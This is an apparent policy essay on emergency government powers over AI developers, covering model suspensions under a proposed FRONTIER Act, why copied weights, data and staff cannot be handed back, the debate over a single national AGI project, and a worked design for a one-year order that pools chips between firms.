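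Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new written finding by the next day. The disagreement probably does not prevent renewal, because the Secretary has to find a foreseeable and material risk, not show that an attack is likely. A court would probably accept a careful explanation of the one-in-50 result. The developer would not get another expedited hearing, because the bill provides one only for provisional orders. It could have applied for rescission by day 75 and, under the 14-day limit, received a written answer by day 89 to use in court.

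The developer might also argue, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models can do the same thing. The bill leaves unclear whether this argument would work. Help with a cyber weapon counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", which favours the developer. But another clause excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a rival model's answers might not qualify for the exclusion.

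The Kill Switch Act would not apply to these test results, since it excludes structured testing. If the model had attacked a hospital on its own and caused $100 million of damage, the Homeland Security Secretary could have shut it down. An order with no written end date would still be in force on day 90, a month after the deadline for going to court. Even if the Secretary had set a 90-day limit, the bill would not prevent a second order over the same incident.

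Under MONITOR's approval requirement, day 89 would have no special importance for a model still waiting for a licence. The developer would have to persuade officials that the retrained model was safe enough, and the one-in-50 result would count against the model for as long as they remained unsure. Under the SAFE AI draft, if the permanent power to block releases had begun, the Secretary could accept that the danger was no longer immediate and still keep the model off the market as unacceptably dangerous.

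An override would change little in this case, because few members would want to release a disputed model against the advice of government testers. If renewing the suspension required their approval, they would have to decide whether to continue it, and the model would be released if they did nothing.

The FRONTIER Act allows a compromise, because the Secretary can rescind part of an order. While testing continued, the developer could supply the retrained model to organisations that officials had checked, much as Lutnick let Anthropic do with Mythos. But the Secretary could also renew the full suspension on day 90 and again on day 180, under the same standard each time. The July text has no equivalent of Ackerman's rising majorities, which would make later renewals harder.

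## What an AI measure changes that cannot be handed back

When an order lapses on day 90, an AI developer regains its legal freedom. How much else it can recover depends on the kind of asset.

### Chips, data centres and training data

Computing hardware is the easiest asset to return. A government that takes over a lab's chips for a year can give the same chips back or pay for new ones. The chips lose value mainly because they age. If a $1 billion cluster stays useful for five years, a year of government use consumes about $200 million of its value, and more if better chips arrive in the meantime. Compensation can cover that loss, but it helps less during the year if chips are scarce and the lab cannot buy replacements at a reasonable price.

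A lab that gives the government a copy of its training data keeps the original and can carry on working. But the data may include user conversations, or text from publishers who never agreed to government access, and deleting the copy does not make officials forget what they have read.

Government data can also enter a company's models. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed a report that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. Until then, models could process classified material but could not be trained on it. A model trained this way has secrets embedded in its weights, and developers have no dependable way to remove particular facts from a trained model. When the work ended, the company could not sell that version and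 would be left with only the models it had kept separate.

### Copied weights

Alcoa could no longer make metal at the government's aluminium plants after its leases ended in 1945, but an official who returns a model's weights may still have a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone.

Some commercial models already run on government machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers at the country's nuclear weapons laboratories share. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced deals to bring AI systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others onto its classified networks, according to Setty's *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (2026).

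The commercial harm from a leftover copy of a model fades quickly. By December 2026, o3 was far behind the models on sale, so a forgotten copy would hardly affect OpenAI's revenue. The security risk can last longer, because a copied model that can help someone break into a hospital network keeps that ability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that stolen weights "cannot be unreleased". The extra risk from one copy disappears only when equally capable models are freely available.

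### What deletion, licences and audits can prove

Suppose the government agrees to delete its copies of a model's weights. An auditor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the original file, search a list of computers for a match and watch officials wipe the drives. This is good evidence that those computers no longer hold the file, but a copy could remain on a backup, on a contractor's machine or on a network the auditor has no clearance to enter. The fingerprint also won't match a copy if even one weight has changed. If officials had trained the model further for their own work, the auditor would have to compare the weights directly or test how the two models behave.

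Encryption can give better assurance. If officials only ever received an encrypted file, and it ran on hardware that needed a key from the lab, the lab could withdraw the key and make every copy useless. But that power is also the off switch the Pentagon feared in its dispute with Anthropic, so a military customer is unlikely to accept this arrangement.

When a licence to use a model expires, further use becomes unlawful, but the weights still work. The lab can enforce its rights only if it finds out about the use, which is unlikely on a classified network. If the licence is irrevocable and has no end date, continued use may not breach it.

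Auditors can also examine access logs, which show who opened a file on monitored machines, provided nobody has altered the logs. It is much harder to establish afterwards what a computer was doing. Hastings-Woodhouse draws a comparison with nuclear inspectors, who can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. In a data centre, inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. An auditor might therefore never learn that someone had used the lab's model to train another by distillation. The second model would have its own weights, so deleting the first would not affect it.

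### Methods, staff and customers

A research method may be short enough to remember. Labs try to protect their "algorithmic secrets", the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes these secrets as poorly secured and says they can readily cross borders.

Suppose three labs pool their research for a year, and one of them brings a technique that cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by 30 percent. Afterward, all three can save $300 million on each such run. The lab that invented the technique still saves as much as before, so the others have nothing to return, but it has lost its cost advantage over them. It could sue to stop them from using the technique. They would argue that their own researchers would soon have found it, and a judge would have trouble deciding whether that was true.

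Staff can return to their old employers when a project closes, but nobody can force them to. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a central project might draft many or even most of the labs' employees. After working together for two years, researchers from three labs would know one another's methods, and some might prefer to start a company together. A suspended lab has a similar problem even if its staff are never pooled with others, because its best people may leave for rivals that can still release their work.

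Customers are even harder to get back. A government can pay a lab for lost sales, but it cannot order customers to return. Many will have moved to a substitute that is good enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It finds that both kinds can do tasks that take less than eight hours, and that the best open-weight model costs 60 percent as much as the leading closed model. A customer who switched during a suspension and now pays less has little reason to switch back.

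### What a year of suspension does to a model's value

A model loses value while it is off the market because others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, at a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, at a level that Fable 5 had reached in June.

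Fable 5 was one of the models under the 18-day export controls in June. If the Commerce Department had kept those controls until 3 December, Anthropic would have got back a model that anyone could roughly match by downloading Ergo, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed. This is an inference from benchmark scores, and it assumes that open-weight developers would have improved just as fast without Fable 5 on the market, which may be wrong if some of them distill closed models.

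Other sources estimate a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

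The table shows how much of a model's value a suspension would destroy, as inferred from these estimates. The calculation assumes that the model earns extra profit only until an open-weight model matches it, that this profit is the same every day, and that the suspension begins on release day.

| Time until an open-weight model catches up | 18 days | 45 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
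| 93 days (Raschka) | 19% | 48% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 15% | 37% | 74% | 100% |
| 10 months (private benchmarks) | 6% | 15% | 30% | 100% |
| 18 months (Interconnects' upper figure) | 3% | 8% | 16% | 67% |

A year's suspension would eliminate a model's extra profit under every estimate except the longest. The estimates vary much more for 90 days, the length of a final order in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. One such order could cost the developer anywhere from a sixth of that profit to nearly all of it.

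The real loss could be smaller, because many customers keep paying for a closed model after an open one matches it. They may want the developer's support or prefer not to run a model themselves. The loss could also be larger, since other closed models often overtake a model before any open-weight one does. The time open models take to catch up also varies. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* reports that no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023, until July 2024. An open-weight model had matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by that December.

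The scope of the order matters even more than these uncertainties. A lab that cannot sell one model can still work on the next one, and may return to the market with something competitive. An order that also stops development or internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, deprives the lab of that next model, and compensation for a year of lost sales would not restore the lost year of research.

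### The case for a single project

Some proposals would put all of these assets at risk at once by merging the leading labs' work into one government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

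Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a project could form without anyone formally nationalising a company. The President might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing capacity to the government's project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Barnett and Scher think a project could also begin as a public-private partnership and later become a full national project, if the government decided it wanted a decisive military advantage.

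*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the state might control AI labs, argues that a merged project is legally, politically and practically unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. It predicts that the government will gain influence through separate policy levers instead. The American measures since 2023 fit that prediction better, though a serious attack or accident could change what is politically possible.

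The best argument for merging the labs is that a single project could set one list of danger signs and stop when it saw them, without losing ground to another American lab. A company with competitors that finds its model is dangerous has to ask whether stopping would just let a less careful rival get ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

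Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, and keeping it halted would need approval from increasingly senior people. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project. Before the project started training a model, used it internally or gave it access to new systems, its engineers would have to show the board evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Separate teams would audit the project's safety work and estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Private labs are under no legal pressure to accept controls this strict.

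A merged project could probably also protect its weights better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, that stopping theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that pooling chips could extend the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause when AI became most dangerous. Barnett and Scher note that if the country later decided to stop development altogether, it would have fewer developers to coordinate.

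Supporters can accept that much of this would be irreversible. The United States built competition in aluminium within a few years of the war, but no government can recall a stolen model or reverse a catastrophe. If the danger is as large and as close as they believe, a permanent loss of competition among AI labs is justified. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the matter is urgent and that the race to build superintelligence has already begun. It also says that such a project would concentrate power in unprecedented ways, and proposes controls like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked.

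Others want public control for reasons that have little to do with an emergency. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that publicly controlled models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. A government that took over the labs for that purpose would have no reason to plan to give them back.

### Why a single project might not dissolve

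Forethought, a research organisation, doubts most of the expected gains from merging the American labs into a single project. China might respond by merging its own labs, which would leave the American lead no larger. A single project's weights would be harder to steal, but China would also try harder to steal them. The government could instead impose strict security on several labs and regulate the race between them. Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether merging the labs would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because of the power the project would hold.

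It also lists the ways this guess could be wrong. Officials might be able to secure one project but not several, or regulation might fail to slow competing labs. China might not have enough chips to speed up. *Safety Features* does not settle the disagreement, because Hastings-Woodhouse does not cover concentration of power, except to advise the project to prepare for an attempted power grab by its own members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) agrees that a national project would be more secure than a corporate one but open to misuse against democracy. It prefers a partnership between companies and several allied governments, which it expects to be less secure than a national project but more legitimate.

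Forethought's concern about power also explains why a merged project could be hard to end. When several labs compete, each has the expertise and the motive to expose another's misconduct, and customers can go elsewhere. A single project could have rules that recreate these pressures, such as a duty to sell access to its models. But the rules would only be policy, so in Forethought's words "they would be easier to go back on". A promise to dissolve the project would have the same weakness, since the people who had to keep the promise would control the most capable AI in the country.

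Those who have thought about how such a project would end mostly consider endings in which the labs do not go back to their owners and resume competing. Barnett and Scher, who consider the whole plan unacceptably dangerous, discuss two such endings, a decisive advantage over other countries and a switch to a worldwide halt. They observe that a switch might require "those in power" to give it up.

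If a government wanted to separate the labs again, one step would be easier than in any earlier industry, because it could give each lab a complete copy of the weights, though it would still have to divide the chips. The labs would then start with identical models and have to compete on price and service until their research diverged. The officials who had wanted a single project for security would probably object, because each copy is another target for thieves.

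The economics need not prevent a separation either. Forethought argues that high training costs point to fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned $100 billion and cost $40 billion to train, two developers could pay the full cost separately, split the revenue and still make $10 billion each. Military secrecy may not require a single project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that if AI becomes an input to thousands of different products, governments can protect their military uses without controlling the whole industry.

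Forethought also describes a much smaller central project, which would probably be the easiest kind to dissolve. It would carry out only safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would then have to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies would keep their customers and much of their staff, but when the project closed they would have to relearn pre-training, which could take a year or more if the project's methods remained secret.

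### Secrecy after the project closes

A government that built AGI for security reasons would almost certainly classify much of the research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which can make information secret no matter who discovers it. But they think it would be legally difficult to apply such a rule to private AI researchers. Stopping people from publishing is a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens, and courts presume such limits unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

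Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a researcher's right to publish a model's algorithms but not its weights. The law is unsettled. In 1996 a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who argued that needing an export licence to publish his encryption program restricted his speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

The government has a much stronger position against people who have worked inside a classified project. To get a security clearance, they sign a lifelong agreement to protect secrets. The Supreme Court enforced a similar promise in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's review. The government took his profits, although it did not claim that the book contained any classified information.

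These agreements would outlast the project and could keep its researchers tied to the state. Someone who had learned a classified training technique could not use it at a commercial lab, or even tell colleagues why they should try a different approach. The safest employer would be a government laboratory or a contractor with cleared offices, where the researcher could keep using what they knew. A lab that got its old staff back would have to work out which parts of their experience it was allowed to use, and might need officials' help.

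Meanwhile, researchers without clearances could discover the same technique and publish it. Officials normally set ordinary secrets to expire after ten years or more, and atomic secrets have no automatic expiry. If open-weight developers are only months behind, a training method could be in common use abroad long before its inventors were free to use it at home.

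## A worked example of an AI order written to end, and the objections to it

Suppose attackers use AI to break into the control systems of American hospitals and water utilities, killing sixty people and causing $4 billion in damage. Thousands of other sites run the same faulty software, so more attacks are likely. A strong AI model can find the flaws much faster than human engineers, but checking all that software in time takes enormous computing power. The Commerce Secretary therefore orders three AI firms to pool 40 percent of their chips, and one of them to contribute its best model, for joint defensive work.

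The three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, own 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 chips, so the pool has 80,000, or 40% of the total. Alder contributes the model and can keep selling it to its own customers. The firms and figures are hypothetical, but most of the clauses address problems that real governments have faced.

### Before the attack

The order would need a law of its own, because the Defense Production Act might not cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says the Act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities could favour either side. An order to serve the government first is close to the Act's normal use, but an order to share a model with two competitors is not. Truman had to give up the steel mills after 55 days because no law authorised their seizure. The new law should also be the only way to impose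 this kind of pooling, so that officials cannot continue it under export controls once the order ends.

The law sets a high threshold for using the power. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage, which is consistent with California's frontier AI law and the top tier of China's disaster plan. The journalist Spencer Ackerman objects to thresholds like this, and reads the one in a draft bill backed by Anthropic (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage) as permission to harm up to 50 people. His criticism would be fair if the threshold decided whether a firm was held responsible for the harm, but here it decides only when the government may commandeer competitors' chips. Ordinary regulation and liability still apply to smaller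 incidents.

Officials must file a disposal plan before the order takes effect, and the order is void without one. The plan states when each firm gets its chips back, who deletes the copies of the model and who owns any improvements to it. By the time Congress passed its law on surplus war plants in 1944, Alcoa had been running most of the government's aluminium smelters for years, which made it much harder to bring in competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse makes planning for the end state "from the beginning" one of three main priorities for a government-led AI project.

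Officials could write most of the disposal plan in advance and add the firms' names and numbers on the day, since they are unlikely to write a good plan in the hours after an attack. Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly advises governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI crises, because decision-makers will have little time and should not negotiate from scratch.

An independent return board has a legal duty to carry out the plan. It has its own staff and three members, none of whom may come from the Commerce Department or the three firms. The commission that sold the synthetic rubber plants is an encouraging precedent, because it found buyers for nearly all of them. But no president ever appointed the director Congress wanted for the Defense Production Act Committee. The law therefore bars any order from starting, or continuing past a renewal date, while a seat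 on the board is empty.

### Day 0

The order's only purpose is to find and repair flaws in the software that runs hospitals, water systems and power grids. It forbids the firms and the government from using the pool for surveillance, weapons or training new models. The Defense Production Act shows the danger of a looser purpose, because its definition of "national defense" now includes energy production and disaster relief.

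The Secretary must publish a finding that the attack met the threshold, with technical evidence from testers outside the department. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that the failure in the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models was the lack of a "trusted, standardized process" for judging the alleged danger and choosing a proportionate response. The finding must also explain why voluntary help is not enough. Roll Call (2026) reports that under Trump's June 2026 executive order, developers can already give trusted partners early access to new models to protect critical infrastructure. If Alder would do the work willingly under that arrangement, the Secretary has no case for compelling it.

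Within ten days, the return board counts the chips and records their age and condition. It also puts a value on the model and lists the staff moving to the joint project and the customers whose work the firms have had to delay. Nobody did this for the railroads in the First World War, and their owners later settled many repair claims for about 30 cents on the dollar.

The chips stay in the firms' own data centres, and the joint project has separate accounts, logins and managers. Engineers on the project cannot work on their own firm's commercial models until they leave it. The American telephone companies resumed normal business easily in 1919 partly because their managers and staff had carried on as before. A drafter could borrow wording from Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to put half of the big AI companies under public ownership. Thomson Reuters reports that the bill would give the companies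 90 days to separate from non-AI businesses and would forbid shared officers and directors.

Birch and Cedar need to run copies of Alder's model on their chips, but their engineers do not need to see its weights. The copies are encrypted and run only on hardware that checks for a key, which the return board holds. Each key stops working on the next renewal date unless the board extends it. Government agencies never receive a readable copy. This clause depends on the security of the hardware, and the older industrial cases do not test it because a smelter cannot be copied the way a model can.

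The Commerce Department pays the firms rent from its own budget. At an assumed market price of $2 per chip per hour, 80,000 chips running around the clock cost $3.84 million a day. The railroads' guaranteed income gave them little reason to control costs, so this rent covers only the hours when a chip is working. Alder also gets a fee for the model. These payments give officials a budgetary reason to end the order. The emergency provisions of the July FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act create no such reason.

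### Day 90

By day 90 the joint team has found 9,000 serious flaws, and the utilities have repaired 5,000 of them. The order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding that another attack on the same scale remains likely and that the pool is still necessary to prevent it. The return board publishes its own opinion on the same day. A renewal needs evidence from somebody who does not hold the emergency power, because American presidents renew national emergencies every year on their own judgement, and the emergency over Iran is now in its 48th year.

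The firms can demand a hearing. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the Secretary would have to justify the order at such a hearing, so the developer would not have to prove its model safe. The order in this example follows the same rule. The rule matters most when the evidence is thin, because without it Alder might have to prove that no further attack was coming.

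A firm can also sue from the first day, and the court has 45 days to rule. The case continues even if the government renews the order, or withdraws it but keeps the right to issue another. Commerce withdrew the June restrictions this way a week after Legion LegalTech sued. Legion had argued that the restrictions exceeded every possible source of legal authority, including an emergency powers law that exempts "informational materials". While a case is pending, the judge can forbid irreversible steps, as the Supreme Court did when it stopped the government from changing steelworkers' pay.

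The three firms also need an antitrust defence like the one in a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. A consortium of nuclear fuel companies, which the Justice Department monitors with the Federal Trade Commission and the Energy Department, already has such a defence (Justice Department 2026). The Energy Department's rules provide for a "plan of action", a written method for carrying out an agreement (eCFR). Alder, Birch and Cedar would write one for each joint task, and the Attorney General would review all of them on day 90.

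Their defence covers joint work only while the order is in force. Congress is considering other ways to let AI firms cooperate. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would create an exemption but limit it for firms that do not act in good faith or that compete unfairly without good reason. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment to a defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record, on joint work against AI security risks. A good-faith test deals with misconduct, but three firms can act in good faith for ten years and still stop competing, so the defence also needs an end date.

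### Day 180

The order can continue past day 180 only if both houses of Congress approve it and the President signs the resolution. The House majority has sometimes suspended the procedure that guarantees a vote on ending an emergency. If it blocked a vote on continuing this order in the same way, the order would lapse.

The pool also shrinks by half, to 20 percent of each firm's chips, unless Congress votes to keep it larger. The department's rent falls to $1.92 million a day. Most of the searching is over by now, and the remaining work is mainly repair, which the utilities do themselves. A smaller pool gives the firms some of their capacity back early and leaves less to dispute at the end. Britain removed its wartime controls in stages, although the shortages there make it hard to tell how much this helped.

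At day 270 the Secretary must make the finding again. If the order runs for the full year, the department will have paid about $1.05 billion in rent.

### Day 365 and the return

The order ends on day 365, and the Secretary cannot renew it or issue another over the same attack. The firms' duty to contribute chips ends automatically. The board's keys also expire that day, so the encrypted copies of Alder's model stop working on Birch and Cedar's machines.

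The return board keeps its powers for another year. It can inspect data centres, settle claims and enforce the disposal plan, but it cannot give the firms new work. Congress kept a similarly narrow power over the railroads in 1920.

An auditor checks that Birch and Cedar have deleted their copies of Alder's model, including any altered versions, and looks for signs that either company has distilled it into its own model. Distillation takes huge numbers of questions, but so does searching software for flaws, so the logs may not show whether either company distilled the model. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The return board should not use those auditors, because the developers pay them.

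The board then publishes a list of everything the order has left behind. In this example, 600 flaws remain in old equipment that the utilities have not yet replaced.

| What remains | Who has it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the 600 flaws | The government's cybersecurity agency | On repair, or day 730 |
| Unsettled claims | The return board | Day 730, then the courts |
| Records of how the firms used the model | The board's auditor | Day 730, by deletion |
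| Antitrust defence for past joint work | The three firms | Never, because lawsuits can come years later |
| What engineers learned about Alder's model | The engineers | Never |

Alder could use the list to claim compensation for its secrets, though it could not recover them. Congress could use the list to see what a similar order would cost. None of the historical cases included a public list like this, so nobody knows how well it would work.

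### A drafting checklist

The last column is a judgement about how well experience with earlier measures supports each clause.

| Clause | The clause fails if | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | It uses a broad term such as "national defense" | Strong |
| Inventory and valuation | The count waits until the return | Strong |
| Separate accounts and staff | Joint staff also work on their firm's own models | Moderate |
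| Short renewals | An official can reuse the last finding | Moderate |
| Antitrust defence that expires | It covers joint work after the order ends | Moderate |
| Disposal plan before the start | Officials can file it later | Moderate |
| Independent return board | Its seats can stay empty | Moderate |
| Return or deletion of weights | Officials hold a copy they can read | Untested |
| Compensation | The money comes from another department | Moderate |
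| Court review | The order can end before the judge rules | Strong |
| Public list of residue | Items have no end date or explanation | Untested |
| Publication of side agreements | Promises can outlast the order in secret | Moderate |

The last clause covers promises that firms make under pressure, such as Anthropic's undisclosed commitments of June 2026. Under this order, any agreement between the department and the three firms becomes public within ten days and ends on day 365 unless Congress approves it.

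### Objections to the deadline

The danger may last longer than the order. Attackers might find a new method in month 11, when only the joint team understands it. The renewals deal with part of this problem, and a genuinely new attack could justify a new order. If the old danger continues past day 365, Congress has to pass another law. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the country still needs the pool then, and a 10 percent chance that Congress fails to act in time if it does. The limit then carries a 3 percent risk of a harmful gap, and someone who thinks an attack could kill thousands might reasonably want a longer one. The firms could also continue voluntarily under a normal government contract, though they would lose the antitrust defence for anything they did together.

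A fixed end also invites opponents to wait. A foreign government could delay its next attack until day 366, and a firm that dislikes the order could lend its worst chips and engineers until the order expires. Waiting would not help the attacker much here, because the repairs outlast the pool. An order that depended on constant monitoring would be much easier to wait out. To deter the firms, this order needs penalties. The July FRONTIER text would allow fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, more than five times the $1.92 million daily rent on Alder's 40,000 chips. Fines are less useful against a firm that sends mediocre engineers, because mediocrity is hard to prove, and good pay would probably work better.

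Renewal may also become routine, as it has for the Defense Production Act, but the cap makes this less damaging. If each decision at days 90, 180 and 270 has a 90 percent chance of continuing the order, the order lasts about 313 days on average. Without a cap, renewal decisions every 90 days at the same odds would give an average of 900 days. Congress could still remove the cap by attaching an extension to a spending bill, and no clause can prevent this, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The shrinking pool is the best protection available, because by day 365 anyone would gain less from an extension.

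### Investment and enforcement

Firms may underinvest when they do not know what the government will take or for how long. Suppose Alder expects a 5 percent chance each year that an order will take 40 percent of its chips for the whole year. Without compensation, this reduces its expected income from chips by 2 percent. If each chip would have earned $3 an hour and the government pays $2, the expected loss is about 0.7 percent. That would probably not stop Alder from building a data centre, though a small firm close to its borrowing limit might worry more.

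The problem is worse when the government needs firms to build something new. A one-year order works for chips that already exist. If the defensive work required a new data centre, the government should pay for it, as it did for the wartime aluminium smelters, and include its sale in the disposal plan.

The most serious objection is that an administration may ignore the clauses. The government has already broken some of its own rules on AI. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that the government missed its deadline for building the framework meant to prevent crises like the one in June. An administration could appoint loyalists to the return board or make findings without evidence.

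Where possible, the design therefore relies on clauses that work without an official's cooperation. The firms' duty, the keys and the antitrust defence all expire automatically. Once the defence ends, Alder, Birch and Cedar risk lawsuits from customers and rivals if they keep working together. The law also lets those customers and rivals sue to enforce the return, because the three firms might choose not to sue in order to stay on good terms with the administration.

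An official could still threaten Alder by saying that its other government contracts depend on keeping the arrangement going, and Alder might never report it. In July 2026, critics suspected something similar after a report that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, which would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes such stakes as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". A well-drafted order can make such pressure illegal and easier to expose, but it cannot protect a firm that is too frightened to complain.

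### The case for permanent public ownership

Some people would object to returning the chips and the model to Alder on day 365, because they think this would give power back to people who should not have it.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives his reasons, which are that AI comes from "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that the public must be able to slow it down. The companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, which would go into a state investment fund worth about $7 trillion. Seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. A 5 percent annual dividend would come to about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American.

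The bill includes no way to unwind it because Sanders does not want one. Newsday (2026) reports that the tax would also apply to any new AI company once its annual AI sales reached $200 million.

Others would go further or have different reasons. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) says the case for exceeding 50 percent is stronger than most people realise. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (not the senator) would wait until investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic, then run the labs' research like a national laboratory and their data centres like a public utility. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

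These proposals challenge the model order's assumption that private ownership is the normal state to return to. That assumption is a political choice. If the public had owned half of Alder on day 0, returning its chips would have meant giving them back to a company that was half publicly owned.

Opponents worry about mixing ownership with regulation. According to Fortune (2026), Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, argues that government stakes in AI companies would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor and lead to cronyism. The conflict is especially sharp in Senator Sanders's plan, because his commissioners would have to slow AI when it became dangerous, but slower growth could shrink the dividend that every American had come to expect. Sanders says that companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government could not lose money on shares it had not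 paid for, but if their value halved, a 5 percent dividend would fall to about $500 a person.

Some people who share the senator's fears reject his solution. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* agrees that the concentration of power among technology billionaires is the most urgent risk from AI, but reaches a "vastly different conclusion" about what to do. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a weapon against workers and would remain one under public ownership.

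A supporter of permanent public ownership could still accept the model order. Congress can vote for Sanders's bill at any time, and a stake that Congress debated openly would be more legitimate than one that officials took in an emergency and never gave back. A half-public AI industry would also need rules for emergencies, because its companies would still have private shareholders, customers and competitors, and the government could order them to pool their chips and then fail to end the order.

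### The case for never granting the power

The opposite view is that Congress should not pass such a law at all, because governments do not give back powers like these. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned conservatives who were considering AI regulations that the next Democratic administration would use those regulations against them, according to The Next Web (2026). The same warning applies to Democrats who trust their own party with these powers.

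The R Street Institute rejects both "hard" state ownership and "soft" versions such as shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships. It sees markets as a process of discovery, in which nobody knows beforehand which firm or method will work best. Officials who controlled AI would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support, and could easily choose wrongly. The institute prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

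Under the model order, the Secretary makes a choice of this kind on day 0 by picking Alder's model. If Cedar's model was better at finding flaws in water systems, the joint team might not discover this for months. The order could reduce this risk by letting the team test all three models in the first week, but buyers in an open market would test many more.

Having the law ready may also make officials more likely to use it, and for increasingly broad purposes, as happened with the Defense Production Act. Careful drafting could make this worse, because legislators might more readily approve a power that looked safe.

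If legislators refuse to pass a new law, though, officials can still fall back on older ones, as they did during the Gulf War and again in June 2026. A consistent opponent of emergency powers would have to repeal or narrow those as well.

The government would then depend on voluntary help. After an attack that killed 60 people, most AI firms would probably offer it. But if each of the three firms had an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all three would agree is only 73 percent. Voluntary help may be enough if any one firm could do the work alone. It is much less likely to be enough if the software is too large for one firm to check in time, or if the firm with the best model refuses.
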